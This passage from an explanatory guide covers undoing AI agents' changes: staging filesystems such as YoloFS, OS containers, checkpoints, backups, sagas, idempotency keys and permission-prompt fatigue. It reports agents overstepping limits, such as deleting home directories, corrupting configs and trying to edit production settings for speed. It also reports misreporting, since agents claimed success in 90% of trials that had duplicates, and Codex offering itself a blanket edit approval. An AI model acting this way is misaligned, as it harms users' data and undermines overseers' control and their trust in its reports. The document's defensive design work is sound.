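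Adding undo to an existing application can take a lot of work. Prakash and Knister's method requires every change to go through a fixed set of reversible operations, but older programs often change data from many places in the code. In Amulet, ordinary undo requires two functions per command and selective undo requires six. Myers and Kosbie found the extra work modest, but they had designed Amulet around command objects from the start. The developer of an older application can start with saved versions of each document and a trash folder, which take less work, and add selective undo later for the edits that agents make most often.

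No undo model works once the history has expired, and recovery gets harder with time even while the history exists. If an agent enters a wrong figure in a spreadsheet in March and a colleague quotes it in a report in June, restoring the old figure corrects the spreadsheet but not the report. The application should therefore keep a short record of what each task changed for much longer than it keeps the old content. People can't restore anything from this record, but they can use it to work out where to look for the consequences.

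## Reversing changes at the level of the operating system

An application's undo history covers only changes made through its own code. A coding agent often works from a shell, where one command can rewrite files belonging to a dozen programs that aren't running. In one of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent installing an MCP server corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, along with all the user's server configurations and access tokens. In 42% of the reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, the damage extended beyond the project folder to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets such as passwords (13%).

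A harness can't reliably prevent such damage by checking the text of commands. A one-line command can start a destructive script, and to block deletions the harness has to recognise `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other ways to delete a file. All of them end in the same kind of request to the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. A safeguard in the filesystem therefore works whichever one the agent uses.

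### What existing tools save

Programmers mostly rely on version control, usually Git, which records a project's state each time someone commits. Versioning filesystems such as ZFS and Btrfs can snapshot a whole directory tree. A union filesystem, such as Linux's OverlayFS, puts a writable layer over a read-only base, so changes are stored in the layer and the base stays the same. A backup is a separate copy, usually on another disk or server.

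| Tool | What it captures | Granularity | Can the agent destroy the history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version control (Git) | Files that someone has added to the repository | Each commit | Yes, because the history is in an ordinary folder inside the project |
| Versioning filesystem (ZFS, Btrfs) | Everything in the chosen directory trees, whoever changed it | Each snapshot | Not with ordinary file commands, but possibly with administrator rights |
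| Union filesystem (OverlayFS) | Every change the agent makes to the files beneath the layer | One combined state, unless the harness adds layers | It can't change the base, but it can overwrite its own earlier work |
| Backup | The folders on the backup's list | Each backup run | Yes, if it can write to the backup disk or account |

Git can't restore files that programmers have set it to ignore, and these often contain passwords or large amounts of data. ZFS and Btrfs snapshots include such files, but they don't separate the agent's changes from anyone else's, so rolling back a whole filesystem can erase the user's later work. The user can copy individual files out of the snapshot instead, but has to know which ones the agent damaged. Both filesystems also use their own disk formats, so many people would have to move their data to a new filesystem before they could use snapshots.

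OverlayFS comes closest to what an agent needs because, from the start, it keeps the agent's changes in a separate layer, and some recent projects use it for this purpose. But it can't return to the state between two commands unless the harness freezes that layer and adds a new one after each command. File lookups get slower as layers accumulate, and in tests by Zhong and colleagues, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots. Renaming a file from the base layer also requires copying the whole file, which is slow for large files.

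### How YoloFS stages changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem for agents, to fill these gaps. It is named after "YOLO mode", programmers' nickname for letting an agent run without approval prompts. YoloFS sits on top of the computer's existing filesystem, so users don't have to move any data. It is the only disk visible to the agent's commands, so they can't reach the real files by another route.

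YoloFS uses staging, which means that it holds the agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. It keeps three things:

- **A file store** holds the contents of new and changed files under plain numbers.
- **A map** records where the agent should find each path that has changed. A path can lead to a numbered file in the store, to a file or folder on the real disk, or to nothing if the agent deleted it.
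- **A journal** lists every change to the map, in order.

The paper illustrates this with a folder, *a*, that contains the files *x*, *y* and *z*:

1. The agent empties *x* in order to rewrite it. YoloFS creates an empty file, number 1, in the store and makes the path *a/x* lead there.
2. The agent writes the new text, which goes into file 1. The journal gets no entry because the map hasn't changed.
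3. The agent deletes *y*. The path *a/y* now leads to nothing, but the real *y* is still on the disk.
4. The agent renames *x* to *y*. The path *a/y* now leads to file 1, and *a/x* leads to nothing.
5. The agent creates a folder, *c*, which becomes number 2 in the store.
6. The agent moves *a* into *c* and renames it *b*. The path *c/b* now leads to the real folder *a*, so YoloFS doesn't have to copy anything.

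The agent now finds *y* and *z* in *c/b*, while the real disk still has *a* with its three original files. When the user reviews the session, YoloFS replays the journal and reports the net result: *a* has become *c/b*, *x* is gone and *y* has changed. The user can commit the changes, discard them or leave them staged for later. The agent can't commit or discard them.

### Returning to an earlier snapshot

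Staging alone would force the user to accept or reject the whole session, so YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal. If the agent later changes a file that was already in the store when the snapshot was taken, YoloFS writes a new copy and keeps the old one. After each command, YoloFS also shows the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted.

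If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot, an operation the paper calls "travel". YoloFS replays the parts of the journal that led to that snapshot and installs the resulting map. It keeps the abandoned part of the journal, so if the agent later finds that the changes it undid were right, it can travel forward to them again. A ZFS rollback, by contrast, discards everything after the restored snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong.

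The agent still decides whether to reverse a change, so it can reverse a good one or keep a bad one. Neither error is final until the user commits the changes.

### Asking about a path

Staging can reverse a write but not a read, so YoloFS controls access to sensitive files separately. The user can give each file or folder one of five rules: allow everything, allow reading only, allow reading but ask before writing, always ask, or deny. A folder's rule applies to everything inside it unless a more specific rule overrides it.

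For example, an agent might build a program that depends on a malicious package, and the package's build script might try to read the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. By default, YoloFS asks the user before a command reads from the home directory, so it pauses the script and shows the user the path and the requested operation. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies the request. The user can also save the answer as a rule that the agent can't change.

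The rule applies to a path, so it doesn't depend on how the agent words its command. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace a word in a file, it wrote a long compound command and offered not to ask again about `sed -i`. Accepting would have let Codex edit any file this way without asking. Approval fatigue makes such broad offers tempting.

### What the evaluation found

To test whether agents would notice hidden damage, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did something destructive. In one, a linter, which should only check code for problems, deleted source files. Some commands ran a short, readable script, while others hid the damage behind several scripts or in a compiled program. The researchers ran Claude Code using Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with and without YoloFS, and didn't tell it to look for damage.

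Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and returned the files to an earlier state in 8 tasks. In one of these, it saw that `make package` had deleted the source folder, the README and the licence, and restored all three before tracing the cause through three levels of scripts.

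In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script had copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal. An installer had overwritten settings with production defaults, and a repair tool had reset configuration files. All these changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but nobody tested whether users would. A line like "Deleted: src/" is much harder to spot in a list of four thousand changes than in a list of four.

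The researchers kept the projects tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, to make the damage easier for the agent to detect. The result shows that a list of changes can help a great deal, but 8 out of 11 isn't a detection rate to expect in a large project. Newer models may well notice more, with or without the list.

A second test used 112 routine tasks, such as reading, copying or deleting a file inside or outside the project:

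| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions for Claude Code without reducing its success rate, but it only tied with Codex, which runs each command in a sandbox first and asks the user only when the command has to run outside it. The interruption count includes only the points where an agent can't continue without the user, so it leaves out the time users would spend reviewing staged changes at the end. A test program answered every request with "allow", so the figures don't show whether people would make good decisions.

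YoloFS is almost as fast as Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. Reading and writing a large staged file was at most 2% slower on YoloFS than on Ext4, while OverlayFS was up to 23% slower. Checking permissions added 4% to the time it takes to look up a file's details and almost nothing to most other operations. In a realistic job, editing and rebuilding the Linux kernel, YoloFS matched Ext4 except for an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files, and OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS.

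Staging has a drawback that these figures don't reflect. Programs outside YoloFS still read the old files until the user commits, so the user could change a file in an ordinary editor while the agent's version is waiting. Zhong and colleagues leave such conflicts to other tools, so a careless commit could overwrite the user's later work. A developer adapting the design could protect that work with a three-way merge, as with application undo.

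YoloFS is also still a research system. It works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI and runs on two versions of the Linux kernel, so most people who use agents on a Windows computer or a Mac can't install it.

### What no filesystem can reverse

Once a program has read a password, restoring every file on the disk doesn't make the password secret again. The same is true if the agent reads it, because the harness passes the file's contents to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers. The user then has to change the password.

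Network requests cannot be undone either. A script with permission to read the project can upload it, because YoloFS controls access to files but not to the network. Shell commands can also delete a database or server in the cloud, which no local snapshot contains.

Rolling back can make matters worse when a task has effects outside the computer. Suppose an agent sends an invoice and notes this in a file. If it then restores a snapshot taken before the note, the note is gone, and the agent may send the invoice again. The harness should therefore keep its record of outside actions somewhere that a rollback doesn't affect.

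### What Windows, macOS and Android offer

Windows has several features for agents, but they mainly limit what an agent can access. One is the agent workspace, a separate Windows session where an agent works under its own account while the user keeps working in theirs. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), last updated that December, the workspace was a preview feature, off by default, that only an administrator could turn on. An agent could get read and write access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In newer preview builds, the user could choose for each agent whether to allow this access always, never or only after a prompt.

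These are the user's real folders, so an agent with access to Documents could delete lecture notes just as Claude deleted Baude's. The workspace keeps the agent out of the rest of the user's profile, but the documentation describes no snapshot of the six folders and no way to undo what an agent does in them. The separate account at least makes recovery easier, because it distinguishes the agent's changes from the user's. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a similar aid for agents in the user's own session. Windows can tag the processes they start.

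A newer feature, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), lets a developer list the files and network destinations an agent may use. Windows enforces the list, and the agent can't extend it. Microsoft announced MXC in June 2026, then released an early preview, and made it generally available in October. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's announcement of the October release, gives the example of an agent that has to update a website. The agent may change the website's code and read the production server's configuration, but if it tries to edit the configuration because that would be quicker, MXC blocks the edit. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that tools for managing these containers through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, were due "soon".

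MXC can therefore block a network connection, which YoloFS can't, but it doesn't restore a file that the agent was allowed to delete. In the website example, the agent could still ruin the code. The two approaches would work well together because MXC would limit what the agent can reach, and staged changes would protect the files inside that limit.

Windows 365 for Agents, which gives an agent its own PC in the cloud, is the closest Microsoft comes to offering a complete rollback. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes this PC as disposable, so a company can discard it if something goes wrong. Discarding the PC also deletes the agent's good work unless someone has saved it elsewhere, and it doesn't reverse changes the agent made to shared files or online accounts.

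To reverse an agent's changes, users mostly have to rely on features that are much older than computer-use agents. A Windows restore point can bring back earlier system files, settings and installed programs, so it might repair a driver that an agent broke, but it doesn't restore personal documents. Time Machine on macOS does back up personal files, but normally only every hour, so a file that an agent creates and deletes between two backups is lost. Neither feature by itself marks where an agent's task began. Android prevents apps from reading or changing each other's private data directly, which limits the damage an agent can do from one app. But an agent that operates another app through its screen can still delete things there, and the user then depends mainly on that app's own undo.

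### What coding agents offer

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code creates a checkpoint at each user prompt, and the `/rewind` command can restore the files, the conversation or both. The tool keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved a snapshot.

The checkpoints have four main gaps:

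- They don't include changes made by shell commands.
- They usually leave out edits by subagents, helper agents to which Claude Code hands part of a task.
- They normally leave out the user's own edits and those of other sessions, unless these affect the same files.
- Rewinding skips files that are symbolic or hard links, which are extra names for a file stored elsewhere. Claude Code shows how many it skipped.

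The first gap matters most because shell commands can delete a lot at once. If an agent deletes the home directory through an unquoted tilde, as in one of the cases above, rewinding won't restore it. The same gap affects developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK, because its checkpoints cover only the file-editing tools, according to its documentation.

Anthropic recommends using Git as well. Git can restore files that a shell command changed, but only if someone had committed them and the agent hasn't damaged the repository. A harness could reverse more of these changes with a shadow repository like the one described earlier, if it takes a snapshot before each shell command.

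Other coding agents rely partly on sandboxes, which don't keep a copy of what a command destroys. When Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses in early 2026, Codex and Cursor had sandboxes on by default. Users had to turn them on in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot in the editor VS Code, and OpenCode had none. Most of these harnesses either make the sandbox optional or offer to rerun a failed command without it. Even with the sandbox on, an agent can delete any project file it has permission to change.

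### Backups and the lost television season

All these tools can fail or miss something, so the user also needs a backup. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of an entire season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, about a month before its premiere. According to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), unnamed sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company had let an AI agent into the server, where it deleted the whole project and with it many hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed only a technical breakdown.

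The story spread quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated it, and also reported that TV4 blamed "the human factor". A few days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found that a person caused the deletion and that no AI was involved. The case is therefore poor evidence that agents delete files. It is still good evidence about backups, because TV4's programme director said that one had failed. The raw footage survived, but the season had to be cut again, and the premiere moved to 2027.

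An agent can also do damage while making the backup. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reported that an agent had mistaken a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. An agent that makes backups needs to read the original files but not delete them.

Keeping agents out of the backup process is safer. A backup program can run under a separate account and fetch the files itself, so the agent never has the password to the backup server. A disk that stays plugged in and writable offers much less protection, because a command that wipes the home directory may also wipe the disk. An online service with a version history, like the one that saved Baude's notes, is a good alternative, as long as the agent can't open the service's website in a signed-in browser and delete the old versions.

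Someone also has to test the backup, because a message that it has finished doesn't prove that anyone can restore the files. A useful test is to restore a sample to an empty folder, open the files and compare them with the originals. At least once, someone should restore a complete project, because an edit may depend on fonts, settings or linked footage that nobody thought to include. In TV4's case, such a test might have exposed the faulty backup while the finished season was still on the server.

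## Delaying and compensating for effects that leave the computer

A working backup would have saved TV4's finished season, but a backup can't remove an email from a client's inbox. Once an effect has left the computer, software can only compensate for it with further actions. Designers therefore try to delay such effects, limit their size, or arrange in advance a way to cancel them.

| Technique | How it works | Where it fits | Main limit |
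|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent writes the message and a person sends it | Rare or sensitive messages | Someone has to read every draft |
| Holding period | The software queues an action and carries it out after a set time unless someone stops it | Messages, posts and payments that can wait | It helps only if someone looks in time |
| Reservation | The agent holds a room or seat and confirms it later | Services that offer provisional bookings | The reservation expires, and it blocks other people meanwhile |
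| Cancellation window | The provider accepts a cancellation until a deadline | Orders, hotels, some tickets | The agent has to know the deadline and the fee |
| Compensating action | A refund or correction offsets the effect | Effects that other people have already seen | It doesn't reverse what they did in the meantime |
| Spending limit | The harness or payment service refuses to go above a total | Purchases and paid services | It caps the loss without recovering any of it |

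Gmail's "Undo Send" holds a message for 5 to 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings. That is enough for someone who notices a missing attachment while clicking "Send", but a person supervising an agent is often looking at something else. An agent's outgoing messages need to wait for minutes, in a list the supervisor can see. If the mail service doesn't offer this, the harness can keep its own queue.

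Spending limits need a rule for payments whose outcome is unknown. Suppose an agent may spend €200 and a payment of €150 times out. If the harness puts the €150 back into the allowance, the agent can pay again and could spend €300 in total. The control system for company agents described in *KedgeFlow* (2026) counts such an amount as spent until there is reliable evidence of what happened. As *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out, a refund changes the state of the purchase but not of the delivery, so an agent that bought access to a database may still have that access after getting the money back.

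### Sagas

The standard way to organise compensations comes from databases. A transaction normally takes effect completely or not at all, and the database usually guarantees this by locking the records involved until the transaction ends. If the transaction takes hours, everyone else who needs those records has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into shorter ones, T1 to Tn, each of which takes effect at once and releases its records. Each step has a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on, although the last step doesn't need one if the saga ends with it. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

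- T1, T2, …, Tn
- T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1, for some j from 0 to n − 1

If an agent has to book three flights and the third is full, j is 2. The system cancels the second booking and then the first.

Cancelling a booking compensates for it, which differs from rolling it back. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, the agent's booking makes 41, and two other customers then bring the total to 43. Rolling back to the saved state would reset the count to 40 and lose both customers' seats, whereas cancelling subtracts one and leaves 42. Other people can also see the effects of the booking before it is cancelled. Someone who found the flight full while the agent held a seat may have flown with another airline, and the cancellation won't undo that.

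Garcia-Molina and Salem noticed that after a crash, an ordinary database can reverse an unfinished transaction from its log, but a saga needs the program that performs the compensation. They suggested storing that program in the database before the step it reverses takes effect. A harness should likewise save the cancellation command, and then the booking number as soon as it arrives, before the agent starts the next step. This matters even more for agents because they are unreliable at working out how to reverse their own changes, as Sah and colleagues' tests showed.

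A saga can also recover forwards, by completing the missing steps. If a hotel's website is down for five minutes, trying again later is better than paying a fee to cancel the flight. Steps that can't be compensated for should come last, after all the others have succeeded.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to agents. Its example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget, with five bookings: the flight out, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and the flight home. The compensation for each booking is to cancel it. The system stores confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and the dependencies between bookings outside the model. If a booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones, replans the affected part of the trip and asks the user to approve the new plan before booking again.

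Chang and Geng describe compensation as restoring the original state, which is too strong when the airline keeps a fee. They also tested the system on scheduling puzzles instead of real bookings, so the experiments don't show how often cancellations succeed. One puzzle shows why the record of completed steps belongs outside the model. A driver had reached the airport at 12:40, and a traffic alert arrived at 1:00. DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025, then produced a new plan in which the driver set off for the airport at 1:05. If a booking agent loses track of a completed step in this way, it can't cancel the step or avoid repeating it.

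### Rewind, repair, replay

Compensating one step at a time is impractical when an error has affected thousands of actions. If a mail administrator misconfigures a spam filter, the server may mishandle messages for hours, and restoring last night's backup would lose everything that arrived since. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built a mail store that recovers in three stages:

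1. **Rewind:** the system restores all stored data, including the operating system, to a point before the error.
2. **Repair:** the administrator corrects the filter, or changes anything else that needs changing.
3. **Replay:** the system repeats the later deliveries and user actions on the repaired server.

Replay requires a separate record of users' requests, because the faulty server's own record may be wrong. A program in front of the server therefore logged each request before the server processed it. It also gave every message a permanent identifier, since the numbers mail programs use to identify a message can change when its folder changes.

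Users may already have read a message that the repaired filter now removes. The system kept a fingerprint of what it had shown each user and compared it with the result of the replay, ignoring new messages and changes in message order. If a message had disappeared or changed, the system put an apology and explanation in the user's mailbox. If the user had deleted a message that the replay later changed, the system could also cancel the deletion and tell the user, who might have kept the corrected version.

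The system also had to keep people outside it informed. When the server rejected a message, the sender immediately got a notice that delivery had failed but that the server would keep trying. The server typically waited four hours before sending the final rejection, which gave the administrator time to fix a faulty setting and deliver the message. After the final rejection, replay no longer delivered the message, because the sender might already have reacted to the failure.

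Brown and Patterson measured the costs with 10,000 simulated users at peak load:

- Logging added 62 milliseconds to an empty delivery session and 484 milliseconds to the median session for reading mail.
- The log needed an estimated 0.45 GB per 1,000 users per day. This leaves out useless data that a bug had added, which more than doubled the log.
- Rewinding took 9 minutes and 50 seconds, most of it spent copying files.
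- Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the requests had originally arrived, so half an hour of traffic took roughly 23 minutes.

New mail waited during the recovery, and users could only read their mailboxes. This disruption seems acceptable for a rare and serious error, although the experiment didn't test whether administrators recovered better with the tool.

An application could use the same method to remove an agent's error and then replay the user's later work. But Brown and Patterson replayed deliveries into mailboxes they controlled. If an application replays an agent's payments to a shop, the shop may charge the user again.

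### When an agent pays or sends twice

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint carries the same risk, even when the software appears to handle it. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tested version 1.15.2 of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, whose documentation said it would resume without repeating completed work. In the test, the first step finished and CrewAI saved a checkpoint, then the second step failed. On resuming, CrewAI ran the first step again, which would have charged a customer twice if that step had been a card payment. CrewAI's counter still ended at the correct value because CrewAI had rebuilt it from the start, so the repetition showed up only in a separate record of outside effects.

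A lost reply can cause a duplicate action even when nothing has been restored. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 trials in which agents used simulated services for billing, email, social posts and similar work. In most trials, the agents' instructions were to do everything exactly once. The table shows how often the six strongest models caused duplicates.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Trials with a duplicate |
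|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply got lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

The models handled lost replies well because they checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again. This check fails when the request is still on its way. Li proves that checking cannot solve this unless the agent knows how late a request can arrive. Until the delayed request takes effect, the agent sees what it would see if the request had vanished. An agent that always finishes the task must resend a vanished request at some point, so it will also resend a request that is delayed past that point.

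Waiting helps only if the delay has a known limit. With the fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking achieved 99% success. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour achieved only 84%, and the average trial took 50 minutes.

A service can prevent duplicates by accepting idempotency keys. An idempotency key is an identifier that the client sends with a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once, and returns the original result if the key arrives again. When Li made every service accept keys, agents used them in 98% of trials with a fault, and the overall share of trials with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. There were no duplicates in the 432 cases where an agent resent a delayed request with its original key. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or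 changed the key when they retried. The services were simulated, but the result follows from how keys work, so it should carry over to any service that implements them correctly.

Letting the model choose the key isn't always a good idea. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write short programs and rewrite them after an error, when some of the program's actions have already taken effect. Of 143 such cases, 30 ended in harm: in 20 the agent duplicated something, in 4 it deleted user data, and in 6 it made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product. In a 17-case pilot with the small model gpt-oss-20b, asking the model to supply identifiers didn't measurably reduce harm, because it gave the same operation a new identifier when it tried again. The stronger models in Li's study rarely did this, but they were usually resending a request, not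 rewriting a program.

The harness could instead derive the key from the content of the request, so that identical requests share a key. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that this would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases. It would also have matched legitimate repetitions in 30 cases, such as when an agent emptied a shopping cart and had to add the same product again. A better key identifies the intended action, such as "first payment of invoice 4107". The harness can assign this key when the agent plans the payment and keep it through every retry. Neither key stops an agent from ordering the wrong product the first time.

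Keys work best together with a log of outside effects, which the harness keeps where no rollback can reach it:

1. Before sending a request, the harness records the action, the recipient, the amount and the key.
2. It sends the request with the key and records the reply.
3. After a crash or a restored checkpoint, it looks for entries without a reply. It asks the service about each one, or resends the request with the same key.
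4. If the service supports neither, the harness marks the outcome as unknown and asks a person.

*Agent libOS* (2026) follows a similar procedure and never treats a timeout as evidence that nothing happened. Many client libraries instead retry automatically, before the error reaches the model. In Li's tests, such retries cut the share of trials without errors or duplicates from 72% to 50%. People can't rely on the agent's report to find duplicates, because the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the trials with duplicates.

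Services don't always require keys, even for payments. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a checkout protocol that requires a key in its ordinary web interface but makes it optional in its MCP version. An agent can therefore send a valid request without a key, and repeating that request can repeat both the payment and the order. In another protocol, a retry after a lost reply could count the same spending twice and use up an agent's allowance too early.

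### Moving a briefing by a day

*Task-State Governance* gives the example of a project briefing that has to move by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement must change while a paid flight stays the same. The times, the room and the 18 attendees in this version are made up. At 10:00 on Monday, a user asks an agent to move Tuesday's briefing to Wednesday.

| Time | Step | Treatment | Way back |
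|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Save the calendar entry and flight details, and block changes to the flight | Protected | None needed |
| 10:01 | Reserve a room for Wednesday until 10:30 | Reserved | Let the reservation expire |
| 10:02 | Queue the calendar change and the announcement for 10:12 | Held | Delete them from the queue |
| 10:12 | Confirm Wednesday's room | Confirmed | Cancel the room |
| 10:12 | Change the calendar and send the announcement, each with its own key | Released | Compensate: restore the entry and send a correction |
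| 10:14 | Give up Tuesday's room | Released last | Compensate: book it again, if it is still free |
| 10:15 | Compare the flight with the saved details | Checked | Ask the user |

The agent delays the calendar change as well as the announcement, so the two don't contradict each other for ten minutes. It confirms the new room before telling anyone, and keeps the old one booked until the announcement is out. Blocking changes to the flight is safer than planning to rebook it after a cancellation, because a new ticket may cost more.

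Suppose the agent has picked the wrong briefing. If the user notices at 10:07, they delete the queued items, the reservation expires, and no attendee hears of the change. If they notice at 10:20, the agent has to compensate in reverse order. It books Tuesday's room again, restores the calendar entry, sends 18 corrections and cancels Wednesday's room. Someone else may have taken Tuesday's room by then, and some attendees may have rearranged their Wednesday.

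A held message can also become out of date. If a colleague asks at 10:09 for Thursday, the announcement held until 10:12 should not go out. TaskVM, the prototype in *Task-State Governance*, numbers each version of a task and discards any action that the agent proposed under an earlier number. A queue can apply the same check just before it releases a message.

Suppose that 4 out of 100 such changes are wrong and that users notice 3 of them within ten minutes. The hold then spares 54 people a false announcement and a correction. The 96 correct announcements each arrive ten minutes late, which hardly matters when the briefing is a day away. If the briefing started at 10:15, however, the attendees would have only three minutes' notice, so the harness should shorten the hold or ask the user to release the message immediately. And if the user has gone to lunch, as Baude had, nobody looks at the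 queue during those ten minutes.

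## Deciding when a person should confirm, and what to show

A confirmation stops the agent until someone answers, so unlike a hold, it doesn't depend on anyone watching a queue. But the answer is only useful if the person has read the question and can tell a wrong action from a right one.

A confirmation dialog usually appears before the user has noticed a mistake, so "Are you sure?" gives someone who has selected the wrong file no reason to doubt the choice. If "OK" has been the right answer many times before, people click it out of habit as part of deleting a file. Someone supervising an agent is in a worse position, because they didn't choose the action and may not know why the agent proposed it.

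### How quickly people stop looking

Habituation is the weakening of a response as the same stimulus repeats. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) observed it using functional MRI brain scans. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015). "Polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance, held people's attention better, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements.

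Repeated warnings can also change people's behaviour, which matters because less visual processing doesn't by itself mean worse decisions; a familiar dialog takes less effort to recognise. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their mobile devices and saw privacy permission warnings. By the end, people heeded the standard warnings much less, while those who saw polymorphic warnings still heeded them at a high rate.

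Changing the appearance of prompts is therefore promising when they are rare and serious. It is less clear whether it would help with a coding agent, which can produce more requests in an afternoon than most people see from app installations in three weeks.

### Warnings that people heed

Web browsers provide the best evidence that warnings can work. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded 25.4 million security warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users in May and June 2013. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of the warnings about malware and phishing sites. When the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, they clicked through 33.0% of Firefox's warnings and 70.2% of Chrome's.

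The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, whereas identity warnings often came from harmless server errors. Chrome also repeated its identity warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered the user's decision. Akhawe and Felt couldn't separate these causes from differences in wording and in the sites people visited. Still, the pattern suggests that people heed warnings that are rare and usually right. An agent's permission requests, by contrast, tend to be frequent and are usually about something harmless.

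Three other findings are useful for designing prompts:

- **Extra clicks didn't deter people.** Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet more people got past Chrome's. Of those who made the first two clicks on Firefox's identity warning, 84% also made the third.
- **Details mattered only where people saw them.** Chrome named the specific problem in the main text, and click-through ranged from 57.4% for expired certificates to 81.8% for certificates from an unknown issuer. Firefox named it only in a second dialog, where it made little difference. People opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link in just 1.6% of cases.
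- **Technical skill may not help.** People who used test versions of the browsers, who are probably more technical than average, clicked through identity warnings more often. Programmers who supervise coding agents may have the same habit.

### Designs that force people to look

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested dialogs that block the risky button until the user has waited or interacted with the important text. They asked people to review online games, one of which seemed to need a Microsoft plug-in. In some cases the installation dialog listed the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft".

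With an ordinary dialog, 53 of 87 people installed the suspicious plug-in, compared with 31 of 96 who had to retype the publisher's name first. Legitimate installations fell only from 63% to 60%. However, 23 of the 31 could later pick the false name out of a list, so they had probably seen it and installed the plug-in anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said that their antivirus software made them feel safe. A prompt therefore has to draw attention to a fact and explain what it means.

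Another of their experiments tested habituation directly. Participants repeatedly answered "Yes" to the same dialog for about two and a half minutes. Then one line of text changed to say that pressing "No" would end the study early. Only 14% of people with the plain dialog responded to the new text the first time it appeared, and highlighting the line in yellow made almost no difference. With designs that blocked the button, 44% to 74% responded, and retyping had the highest rate.

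These figures may be somewhat high, because people annoyed by the blocked button had more reason to try "No". Even after people had learned to swipe the mouse across the text, doing so added three to four seconds per prompt, which would add up to 15 to 20 minutes a day for someone who answers 300 prompts. Designers should save such measures for the few actions that justify them.

### What people do with agents' requests

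Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of damaged files, and the user's review was among the causes in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had told the harness to approve everything automatically. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision, as when it showed a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py`. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

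In *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), only 3 of 16 users of AI agents said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they use "Always Allow" to make the prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures are probably worse.

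About three quarters of the practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This suggests people still have some attention to give if the harness doesn't use it up by asking about routine reads. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

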